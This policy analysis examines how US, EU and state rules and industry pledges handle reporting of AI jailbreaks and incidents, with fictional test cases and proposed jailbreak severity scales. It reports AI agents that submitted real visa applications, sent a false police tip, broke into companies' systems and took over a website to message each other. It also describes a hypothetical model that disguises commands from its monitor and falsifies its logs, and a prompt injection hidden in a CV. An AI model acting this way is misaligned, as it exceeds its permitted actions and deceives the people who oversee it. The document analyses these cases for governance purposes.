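On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

Unlike the testing framework, the Accord is public. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points, which concern how the companies supervise themselves. The companies promise internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. Outside auditors will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board will review progress. Duball's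 account includes no promise to tell the government about a jailbreak.

The companies later agreed to deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

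An auditor could find evidence of a jailbreak that the company had not disclosed, as an auditor in Illinois might. But she would report it to the company that hired her, and the Accord as described does not require her to tell anyone else. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell other developers' models, did not sign the Accord. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5.

### The October demand for incident reports

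The federal government came closer to a reporting rule in October, after Anthropic disclosed several things its models had done without instructions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. One model was supposed to practise filling in a visa form, but when the practice page failed to load, it found the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

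The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Axios called this a mandate in its headline, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

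Hoefer says the task force is also looking at jailbreaks. If Michael's process covers jailbreaks before anyone misuses them, it would go further than the California, New York and Illinois laws. Whether it does will depend largely on how it defines an incident. A company might reasonably think that a jailbreak it found in its own tests and fixed the same afternoon was not an incident, but an official who remembers June might disagree.

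The National Security Agency (NSA), the federal standards institute NIST and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA then published more detailed advice, but it is of little help with jailbreaks. Their voluntary practices cover incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. NSA (2026) announced the practices on behalf of all three agencies.

The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Nobody outside the company has to be affected, so in that respect the definition is much broader than California's. It plausibly covers the visa applications. The agencies also set up channels for reporting near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

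But Hoefer points out that the definition of a control incident excludes cases caused primarily by an adversary's instructions. This excludes a typical jailbreak, because the model does what the user asked. If a hospital's agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email, that would be an attack on the agent, not a control incident.

Mixed cases are harder. Suppose a user jailbreaks an agent to get help breaking into one company, and the agent then breaks into a second company that the user never mentioned. The jailbreak made the second break-in possible, but one could argue that the agent's own action was the primary cause and that the break-in would therefore count.

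### What companies tell each other

Companies also share information about jailbreaks among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to do so. The agreement covers vulnerabilities and ways of getting around safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse models, and worrying new capabilities. A jailbreak fits the first category as soon as somebody finds it, even if it has done no harm.

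Direct warnings between developers could work faster than a report to a regulator. If Google learned that a jailbreak worked on its model, it could warn Anthropic and OpenAI the same day, and their engineers could check their own models before attackers tried it there. A government office receiving the same report would have to find someone who understood it and then work out whom to warn.

The agreement is between companies and does not give governments a right to see what the members share. Officials would learn of a jailbreak through it only if a member chose to tell them. The public can't judge how well the arrangement works because the members exchange the information privately. xAI and Nvidia, which later signed the White House Accord, were not among the agreement's original signatories.

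In 2023, seven companies made earlier voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), these included sharing information with governments about managing AI risks. The pledge itself mentioned attempts to circumvent safeguards, meaning jailbreaks, but the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information.

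At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also agreed to work toward sharing information and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They did not agree to report particular jailbreaks by any deadline, and laws in Europe and U.S. states have since superseded much of what they promised.

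### What makes a promise binding

President Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A promise can still influence what a company does if breaking it would harm the company.

The strongest pressure comes from export controls. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so Anthropic has no licence that Commerce could revoke, but it has been warned that the controls could return. Commerce can also act quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls and did not need to.

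That makes the threat credible but badly suited to small failures. If Anthropic reported a moderately serious jailbreak a week late, Commerce could hardly take Fable 5 away from customers worldwide over it, and would probably only complain. If Commerce did restore the controls, Anthropic could challenge them in court, where nobody has yet tested the legal basis for the first order.

Laws against false statements are more predictable. It is a federal crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. A company that told the Commerce Department it knew of no serious jailbreaks while its engineers were fixing one would risk prosecution. Saying nothing would usually be safe, unless the company had a separate duty to disclose.

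A public promise can also mislead customers or investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which might include advertising a reporting policy that the company ignores. However, Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Investors may be a more serious concern for Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public. If it falsely told them that it reported significant jailbreaks to the government, they could sue once this became known.

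California law offers the simplest way to make such a promise enforceable. If Anthropic put its June 30 promise into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company broke it, even if the jailbreak harmed nobody. The meaning of "significant" would still be open to argument.

Federal purchasing could work similarly. An agency that buys access to a model could contractually require the seller to report any bypass of certain safeguards within, say, three days. The contract could define the bypass precisely and set a proportionate penalty, which an export order cannot easily do. But it would bind only companies that want government business. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that the government may use its buying power to get concessions that have little to do with safety.

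All of these pressures create legal risk for companies that report honestly. A good report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Unless the government offers some protection for voluntary reports, a company's lawyers will have good reasons to keep them short.

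Events in 2026 suggest that companies disclose some serious incidents even when no law requires it. Nolan reports that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each said publicly that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public also learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that had been attacked. GovAI considers the voluntary investigations that followed useful but too limited to answer some important questions. Because a harmless jailbreak has no victim who could report it, the government depends even more on whoever found it.

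### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics say these arrangements amount to a licensing system. A licensed company may sell its product as long as it meets certain conditions, and the government can revoke the licence. Similarly, Anthropic may sell Fable 5 but has agreed to report malicious activity, and Commerce has warned that the restrictions could return if the company fails to do so.

Other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and may treat government requests as orders. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't "optimal". Even David Sacks, who later defended the action against Anthropic, had reportedly warned Trump in May that voluntary reviews could "harden into de facto licensing". The source is a blog, FN Post's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), so the report deserves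 some caution. But Trump did postpone a planned signing that month because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's lead in AI.

The government says it prefers cooperation. Under the June order, taking part in reviews is voluntary, and Lutnick has said that Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export its models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said he had seen "tremendous self-policing". On this view, the export controls were an emergency measure against one company, and most developers can release models without asking for permission.

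That answer is fair for most of the industry but weak for Anthropic. A company isn't really volunteering when it agrees to conditions to get its product back. The arrangement also lacks some of the protections a licensing law would normally offer, such as published criteria and a clear way to appeal. Anthropic can't look up which jailbreaks it must report to keep selling Fable 5, because that depends partly on how officials interpret a few words in a letter.

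Supporters and critics of self-regulation disagree about what should come next. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight.

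For reporting jailbreaks, the second view is more convincing. Self-regulation can cover harmless jailbreaks that the statutes don't, but only if companies also report the embarrassing ones, and the most candid company now takes the greatest risk. Anthropic has asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers. It has an obvious interest in this because its competitors have not had to accept the conditions in Lutnick's letter. If the same jailbreak worked on Fable 5 and a rival's model, Anthropic could lose its export rights for not reporting it, while the rival might only have departed from its usual practice of cooperating.

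## Six bypasses tested against each rule

This section applies every rule to the same six fictional cases to show how the rules differ. The cases take place in 2028, when all the rules are in force. They all involve one developer, which sells a general-purpose model and has signed the European Commission's voluntary code for such models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Like Anthropic, the developer has also promised to notify the US government of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns".

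The developer is large enough for every law to apply to it, but a smaller one might face only the European rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in a comparison of the laws that the EU's duties generally start with models trained using 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three states. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

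1. Before release, the developer's own testers find that the model will explain how to make one particular toxin if they ask for the recipe as a scene in a play. Engineers fix this within two days.
2. A month after release, a researcher sends the developer a universal jailbreak. The developer knows of no misuse.
3. Someone posts a jailbreak online. A gang uses it to get help breaking into the payment systems of 200 companies and steals $40 million. Nobody is hurt.
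4. An attacker uses a jailbreak to get the model to write ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays. He picks a hospital and releases the ransomware there. The hospital's network shuts down, and two patients die.
5. Another company has just launched a hiring system built on the model. An applicant hides instructions in white text in his CV, telling the system to reject everyone whose name comes from a certain region. It rejects 900 people, and the employer never looks at their applications.
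6. The developer uses an unreleased model to write its own software. The model works out which commands the monitoring program flags, disguises them and puts false entries in its log. It does this only to finish a job faster, and nothing goes wrong.

| Case | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | California | New York | Illinois | Anthropic's promise | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
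| 1. Fixed before release | No | No | No | No | No | Probably not | Harm |
| 2. Universal jailbreak, no known misuse | No incident report, but probably an updated model report | No | No | No | No | Yes | Harm |
| 3. $40 million theft | Probably, in 5 days | No | No | No | No | Yes | Scale |
| 4. Hospital attack | Yes, in 5 days, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Who directed the attack |
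| 5. Hiring system | Probably, in 15 days | Yes, in 15 days, or possibly 2 | No | No | No | Unclear | Causation |
| 6. Model that hides its work | No incident report, but perhaps an updated model report | No | Probably, in 15 days | Probably, in 72 hours | Probably, in 72 hours | No | Who directed the conduct |

No statute requires the developer to report case 2, even though a universal jailbreak is the most worrying kind. In the EU, the kind of harm matters most, so the developer has to report the $40 million theft, the hospital attack and probably the hiring case to the AI Office. The state laws, including California's, mostly require a catastrophe, so they cover none of these three. But they also cover models that deceive their developers, so the developer probably has to report case 6 under them, even though nobody was harmed. It doesn't have to report that case to the AI Office.

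The column for high-risk systems is nearly empty because only case 5 involves a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk.

### Before anyone is hurt

Case 1 is easy to decide under the statutes because there was no harm and no deception by the model. The AI Office may still learn of the bypass from the developer's first model report when the model is released. That report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. A test that produced a toxin recipe could well belong there, even though the engineers have fixed the problem. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, though this exchange is unlikely to be among them.

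Anthropic's promise is harder to apply. The bypass is narrow, but it could still be significant if the one thing it unblocks is help with a weapon. The promise probably doesn't cover this case, because nobody outside the company could have used the bypass. If it also worked on a model already on sale, the developer should notify the government.

In case 2, the researcher's jailbreak hasn't led to any of the harms on the EU's list, and the deception came from the researcher, not the model, so none of the rules requires an incident report. The developer probably does have to update its model report under the Code, but it can fix the problem first. A developer must finish the update before releasing a change only if that change is the reason for the update, and here the reason is the jailbreak.

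That duty comes from a voluntary code. METR notes that developers who decline to sign it, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission might expect Meta to have an equivalent of an updated model report, but Meta could fairly reply that the Act's own reporting duty covers only serious incidents. In the United States, the developer would have to warn the government about case 2 only because it had promised to.

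### The stolen money

The developer wouldn't have to report case 3 in any of the three states because the harm was too small. The gang stole $40 million, well below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, and nobody was injured. Even if news of the theft cut the victims' market value by $2 billion, the developer wouldn't have to report it, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes losses in the value of shares.

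In the EU, one of the developer's two possible reasons to report is the Code's requirement to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, which fits a gang's break-in to 200 payment systems. But a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four harms in the Act. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include such breaches.

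The second reason is serious harm to property, which the Act does list. The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems supports counting the theft as harm, because its test is whether the owner can still use the property, and a company can't use stolen money. A lawyer for the developer could argue that the money only changed hands and wasn't harmed, but the text favours reporting. On this ground, the developer would have 15 days to report instead of five.

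The Act sets no minimum amount, which weakens any argument by the lawyer that 200 thefts averaging $200,000 are too small to be serious one at a time. The draft guidance also says that seriousness should generally take account of the scale of the harm and its monetary value. The Code lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report, provided it meets the deadline for the first.

A developer that is unsure about case 3 has good reason to file because the penalties differ so much. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. In California, the maximum for failing to report an incident is $1 million.

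Filing a report doesn't rule out an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

### The hospital attack

Case 4 is clearly reportable in the EU. For the deaths alone, the developer would have ten days to report, but the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches shortens that to five. If the disruption to the hospital is also irreversible, the developer has only two days, but finding out whether the hospital can recover its records may take weeks. For high-risk systems, the Commission's draft guidance sensibly calls for an initial report if the question is still open after two days. The Code has no such instruction, but a cautious developer would do the same.

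The state laws probably don't require a report, partly because so few people died. Even if the ransomware had spread to 40 hospitals and killed 60 people, the attack might not count as a catastrophe, because a man chose the target and released the ransomware himself.

The developer would then have to report only if the jailbreak itself counted as a loss of control. An argument for that broad reading is that courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include promptly informing the authorities of risks to public safety.

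The text favours the narrow reading, under which the attacker controlled the model throughout. If every successful jailbreak were a loss of control, a developer would have to report any misuse that injured one person, and the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries would hardly matter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act repeat California's wording, so the answer should be the same in all three states.

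The result would change if the attacker had let a jailbroken agent act freely and the agent had picked the hospital itself. Neither the developer nor the attacker would then have directed the agent's choices, so the developer should report the deaths.

### Linking the bypass to the harm

The hospital case also shows how differently the rules treat causation. Suppose one patient died in intensive care because the monitoring equipment failed. The other had a heart attack and died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. His doctors think he would have had about an even chance of surviving if the nearer hospital had been open.

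Because the EU's definition covers indirect harm, harm caused by the longer ambulance ride still counts. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, and the first death easily meets that standard. The second death is borderline, because the draft guidance uses both "reasonable likelihood" and "more probable", and an even chance might satisfy one but not the other. The developer has to report the attack anyway, but this question would matter if only the second patient had died.

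The state laws don't mention indirect harm. A loss of control must be "causing" death or injury, and a developer could say that the attacker caused the deaths. The wording for catastrophic risks is looser, because the developer's work on a model, or release of one, need only "materially contribute" to the disaster. Gluck notes that an earlier version of New York's law had a stricter causation test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. A developer could have argued that a criminal's free choice is not a probable consequence of selling a chatbot, but that argument is much weaker now that lawmakers have removed "probable consequence" from the law.

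Attackers usually combine a model's output with other tools. The states exclude harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model materially contributed. The developer could rely on this exclusion if the attacker in case 4 had bought finished ransomware and asked the model only to translate the ransom note, but not if the model had written the part that spread through the network.

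The EU's test works poorly when an incident involves several AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft guidance for concentrating on single agents and assuming that each incident has one cause. Suppose the attacker had used two jailbroken agents from different companies, and each had broken into the hospital independently and could have shut down the network alone. The guidance asks whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction. Each company could answer yes, because the other company's agent would still have caused it, so neither would report the incident.

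The guidance refers to the harm "in its concrete form", so a regulator could argue that one agent alone would have produced a slightly different attack. But an explicit statement that both companies must report would be better.

### The hiring system

Causation is easier to establish in case 5 because the draft guidance includes a very similar example. In that example, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer pursues only the applications that pass this first check. The Commission treats the system as an indirect cause of the harm. The employer in case 5 relied on its system in the same way.

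Whether the applicant's hidden commands break the link is harder to settle, but the text favours a report. The provider could argue that hiding commands in a CV is the kind of unexpected use that the Commission would exclude. But the user of a hiring system is the employer, who used it as intended, and the applicant only supplied a document. Hidden instructions are also a well-known kind of attack, so a provider should foresee them.

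The breach must also be on a large scale, so rejecting 900 people because of their names probably qualifies, but rejecting three probably doesn't.

The deadline is normally 15 days, but it falls to two if the case is also a "widespread infringement". A case can qualify if it harms the collective interests of people in at least two EU countries, not counting those where the unlawful act began or where the provider or employer is based. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. Fair hiring isn't among them, but it seems to fit the guidance's description of a collective interest as one that a group of people share. If the provider and employer are both in Ireland and the rejected applicants live in France and Spain, the provider should plan on two days.

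The model's developer probably has to report as well. The Code covers breaches of fundamental-rights obligations that a model indirectly led to, and the hiring system used the developer's model to sort the CVs. The developer could report to the AI Office while the hiring company reported to a national authority. But the developer would probably know about the case only if the hiring company told it.

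The state laws don't apply, because an unlawful rejection isn't death, injury or property damage. It's unclear whether the promise to the US government applies. A hidden instruction that works on one product may work on others built on the same model, which could make it a significant jailbreak. But the promise is mainly about security, and American officials may have little interest in a European hiring dispute.

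### The model that hides its work

In case 6, the model bypassed its developer's controls without being asked. The promise about jailbreaks and misuse doesn't cover this because nobody jailbroke the model.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies here, because it exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026). The developer could say that its unreleased model falls under this exemption. A regulator could answer that the company was using the model for everyday work, not testing it. The Code supports the regulator's reading, since its reporting duty covers a model's whole life. But under either reading, the developer does not have to file an incident report, because none of the listed harms occurred.

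The developer may still have to update the model report for a similar model already on sale if the episode counts as a near miss. The Code's definition of deception includes evading oversight, so the developer would find it hard to dismiss the episode as a harmless glitch.

The state laws fit the case much better. The model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and it did so during ordinary work, not in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The only real dispute is whether it did so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer would argue that a model hurrying through a programming job endangers nobody's life. The other side would argue that a model able to fool its monitors about a programming job may also be able to fool them about a cyberattack.

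The text supports the second reading because it depends on what the behaviour demonstrates, not the damage it did. A reasonable test is whether the same trick would have hidden something dangerous. In case 6 it probably would have. If the model had only understated how long a job took, the trick would not have hidden anything dangerous, so the developer would have nothing to report.

This answer deserves some caution because, according to Fischer and Presta, none of the breakouts so far, in which AI agents escaped their limits, has clearly met the states' definition. But the states may learn of case 6 even if the developer decides that it doesn't qualify. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar rules. A proper assessment would have to include the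 episode, though the state might get only a brief summary several weeks later.

### What the company knew, and when

The reporting periods also start at different times under different rules. Suppose that on day 1 of case 6, an engineer notices that the model's log doesn't match the server's records. On day 4, she finds the false entries. On day 25, the safety team concludes that the same trick could have hidden a cyberattack.

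Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), as in Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72-hour reporting period. A strict regulator would count from day 4 and expect the report by day 7. The developer could argue that it had no basis for a belief about catastrophic risk until day 25, which would give it until day 28. The regulator's reading is stronger if the engineer could already see what the trick could hide.

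California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". The report is due by day 19 if the developer discovered the incident when it found the false entries, or by day 40 if discovery came only when it understood how serious the incident was. The statute lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, which suggests that lawmakers expected the first version to be incomplete. This supports the day 19 deadline but doesn't settle the question.

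Anthropic's promise applies once the company has "identified" a significant jailbreak or misuse pattern. Since it also promises to investigate before notifying anyone, a thorough investigation could delay the warning for a long time. In Australia, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and later admitted that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI sent the news to a general public inbox.

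Outsiders can find it hard to check whether a developer met its deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concerns a dormant website that OpenAI's agents took over and used to send each other messages. The incident happened in the spring, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when.

In cases 3 and 4, the developer may not learn of the incident until the police contact it. The Code requires the developer to look for such cases, so not knowing about one is a weak excuse in the EU. The state laws require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents but don't specify where they must look.

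The difference matters most for case 2, in which the developer knows of no misuse. If the developer searched its records and found that a gang had already used the jailbreak to rob 200 companies, the bypass would fall under case 3, and the developer would probably have to report it to the AI Office within five days. A developer that never searched could still truthfully say that it knew of no misuse.

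## How the severity of a jailbreak is scored

Anthropic promised to tell the US government about "significant" jailbreaks but did not define the word. A shared severity scale could define it. In July 2026 the company published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon and other partners. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

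### The four axes

A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real problem. Anthropic had outlined the same axes on June 30, in wording reprinted in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis of the proposal by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

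| Axis | What the scorer asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Output at an expert's level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
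| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

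Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4 and is the hardest axis to judge. The scorer has to compare the jailbroken model with what attackers already have, such as scanners that look for known flaws and public collections of attack code. The score also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws in a bank's software but only three are real, an attacker would still need an expert to find those three, so the score is lower.

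Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A technique that takes weeks of careful prompting but produces an attack no human expert has thought of would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

### From four scores to a level

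The scorer adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if the score for capability gain is zero, the scorer stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

The scale needs this exception because addition alone would overrate some jailbreaks. For example, a prompt posted all over social media might get a model to recite textbook descriptions of any cyberattack. It would score high on three axes because it works on the first try, covers every type of attack and is easy to find, but it would give attackers nothing they couldn't read in a library.

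The levels are also roughly logarithmic. If an extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by about the same amount, adding points is equivalent to multiplying risks. A true zero on one axis makes the product zero but not the sum of points, so the draft handles that case with a separate rule.

No other axis can end the scoring early. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but the scorer still adds its scores from the other axes.

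The provisional level is a floor. The scorer may raise it if the rubric seems to underestimate the real risk, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising a level:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses into something materially worse.

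The ban on lowering the score makes sense if the developer does the scoring, because a company under pressure can always find a reason why its own case is less serious than its score indicates. But the ban does not stop the company from choosing lower numbers in the first place.

The draft doesn't make clear whether a scorer may raise the level of a jailbreak scored at zero. It says scoring ends at zero, but it also allows a higher level whenever the rubric underestimates the risk. A company would probably want a zero to be final, while a worried government would probably want scorers to be able to raise it.

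### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, logging software built into a huge number of programs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's computers.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical scenarios, set in December 2021, someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell, a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. In these scenarios, no other tool or model can do this, so the capability gain is large. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would hold down the total. But the scorer could then raise the level, because Anthropic gives this kind of output as a reason for doing so.

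In another scenario, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and uses it to find the same flaw. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each case, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but a CJS level can go out of date as a result. "CJS-3" means little without a date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison.

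### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 shows how much a severity score depends on capability gain. The table gives two scores for the bypass, one based on the facts that favour Anthropic and one based on those that favour the government. Both are estimates, since neither side has published its own score.

| Axis | Facts that favour Anthropic | Facts that favour the government |
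|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because much weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Up to 4, because the bypass opened the way to Mythos's hacking abilities |
| Breadth | Low, because the technique was narrow | High, if it opened those abilities in general |
| Ease of weaponization | Middling, because the researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts | High, because a plain request to fix the code got past the refusal |
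| Discoverability | 0, because Amazon reported it privately | High, because anyone might try the wording, and a China-linked group may already have done so |
| Result | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

Capability gain determines the result. If Anthropic is right about it, the bypass would be CJS-0 even if the government were right about every other axis.

Anthropic's case for a zero relies on comparing Fable 5 with other AI models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The June 30 wording clearly allows this, because it counts weaker AI models among the existing tools. The July draft gives scanners and similar software as examples and adds "comparable publicly deployed resources", which most naturally includes chatbots. If a scorer left chatbots out and ordinary tools couldn't have written the exploit, the gain would be above zero and the other three axes would count again.

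A more serious problem is that Amazon's researchers tried the wording only on easy targets. A tester could settle the question by collecting flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't, then asking Fable 5 to fix the code that contains them. If the bypass exposed many of those flaws, the capability gain would be high and the government's alarm would look much more reasonable.

Two of the draft's rules on discoverability conflict. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon's technique arguably met both conditions. It also didn't stay secret, since Katie Moussouris published the wording after reading the paper.

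A jailbreak can score CJS-0 even when one of Fable 5's safeguards has failed. In the same July post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests seek help that both attackers and defenders need. Finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, and Anthropic is willing to allow much of it. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block it. An important safeguard therefore failed when Amazon obtained its one exploit, even if that exploit was useless to an attacker.

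Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and the rule that decides this case favours Anthropic. The rule therefore deserves scrutiny, although Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is one of the companies working on the draft. The principle is also good in general, because it makes little sense to treat a model as dangerous for providing what any attacker can get elsewhere for free.

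### The Frontier Model Forum's rating system

A second proposal came from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the companies' agreement to share information about jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10, 2026, that the Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. The article's headline lists three criteria: capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

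These closely resemble three of the four CJS axes, with "scope" corresponding to breadth and ease of deployment to ease of weaponization. The fourth axis, discoverability, is missing. Dropping it would remove the conflict over secret but obvious techniques, and a jailbreak would no longer become more severe just because someone published it. But a headline can easily leave out a criterion, so this is weak evidence that the Forum has dropped it.

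The Frontier Model Forum could give a scale broader backing than Anthropic's partners can. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum's board had members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's support would matter most, because a scale used by only one of the two best-known developers would be of limited help to a government comparing them. However, a company with a board seat may not endorse every proposal, and xAI had no seat.

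Ferreira's headline refers to AI jailbreaks in general, not only those used for hacking. That leaves open whether the Forum's criteria would work for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. The Forum has usually handled such weapons separately from hacking. Its *Publications* page lists a 2025 paper on biosafety thresholds, another on reporting tiers for biological safety tests, and a 2026 report on advanced cyber risks.

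### What CVSS measures

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, scores each software flaw from 0 to 10. Security teams, software companies and regulators have used it for nearly two decades, and Resilient Cyber notes that Anthropic cited it as a model for its own scale.

Log4Shell's CVSS score has been 10 since 2021 because CVSS mainly rates how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. A company that never installed the patch is as exposed as it ever was. CJS rates only what a jailbroken model adds to the attacker's abilities, so a jailbreak involving Log4Shell can score CJS-0 even though the flaw itself scores 10.

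Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. A severe flaw may be in a system that nobody can reach from the internet, while attackers are exploiting a milder one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses SSVC, a decision method meant to take more account of circumstances.

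The same jailbreak technique might work on a shop's customer service chatbot and on an AI agent that can change the shop's payment system. Resilient Cyber argues that these are very different risks, but CJS has no axis for what the model can access or do without supervision. A business could adjust the score for this itself, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores either.

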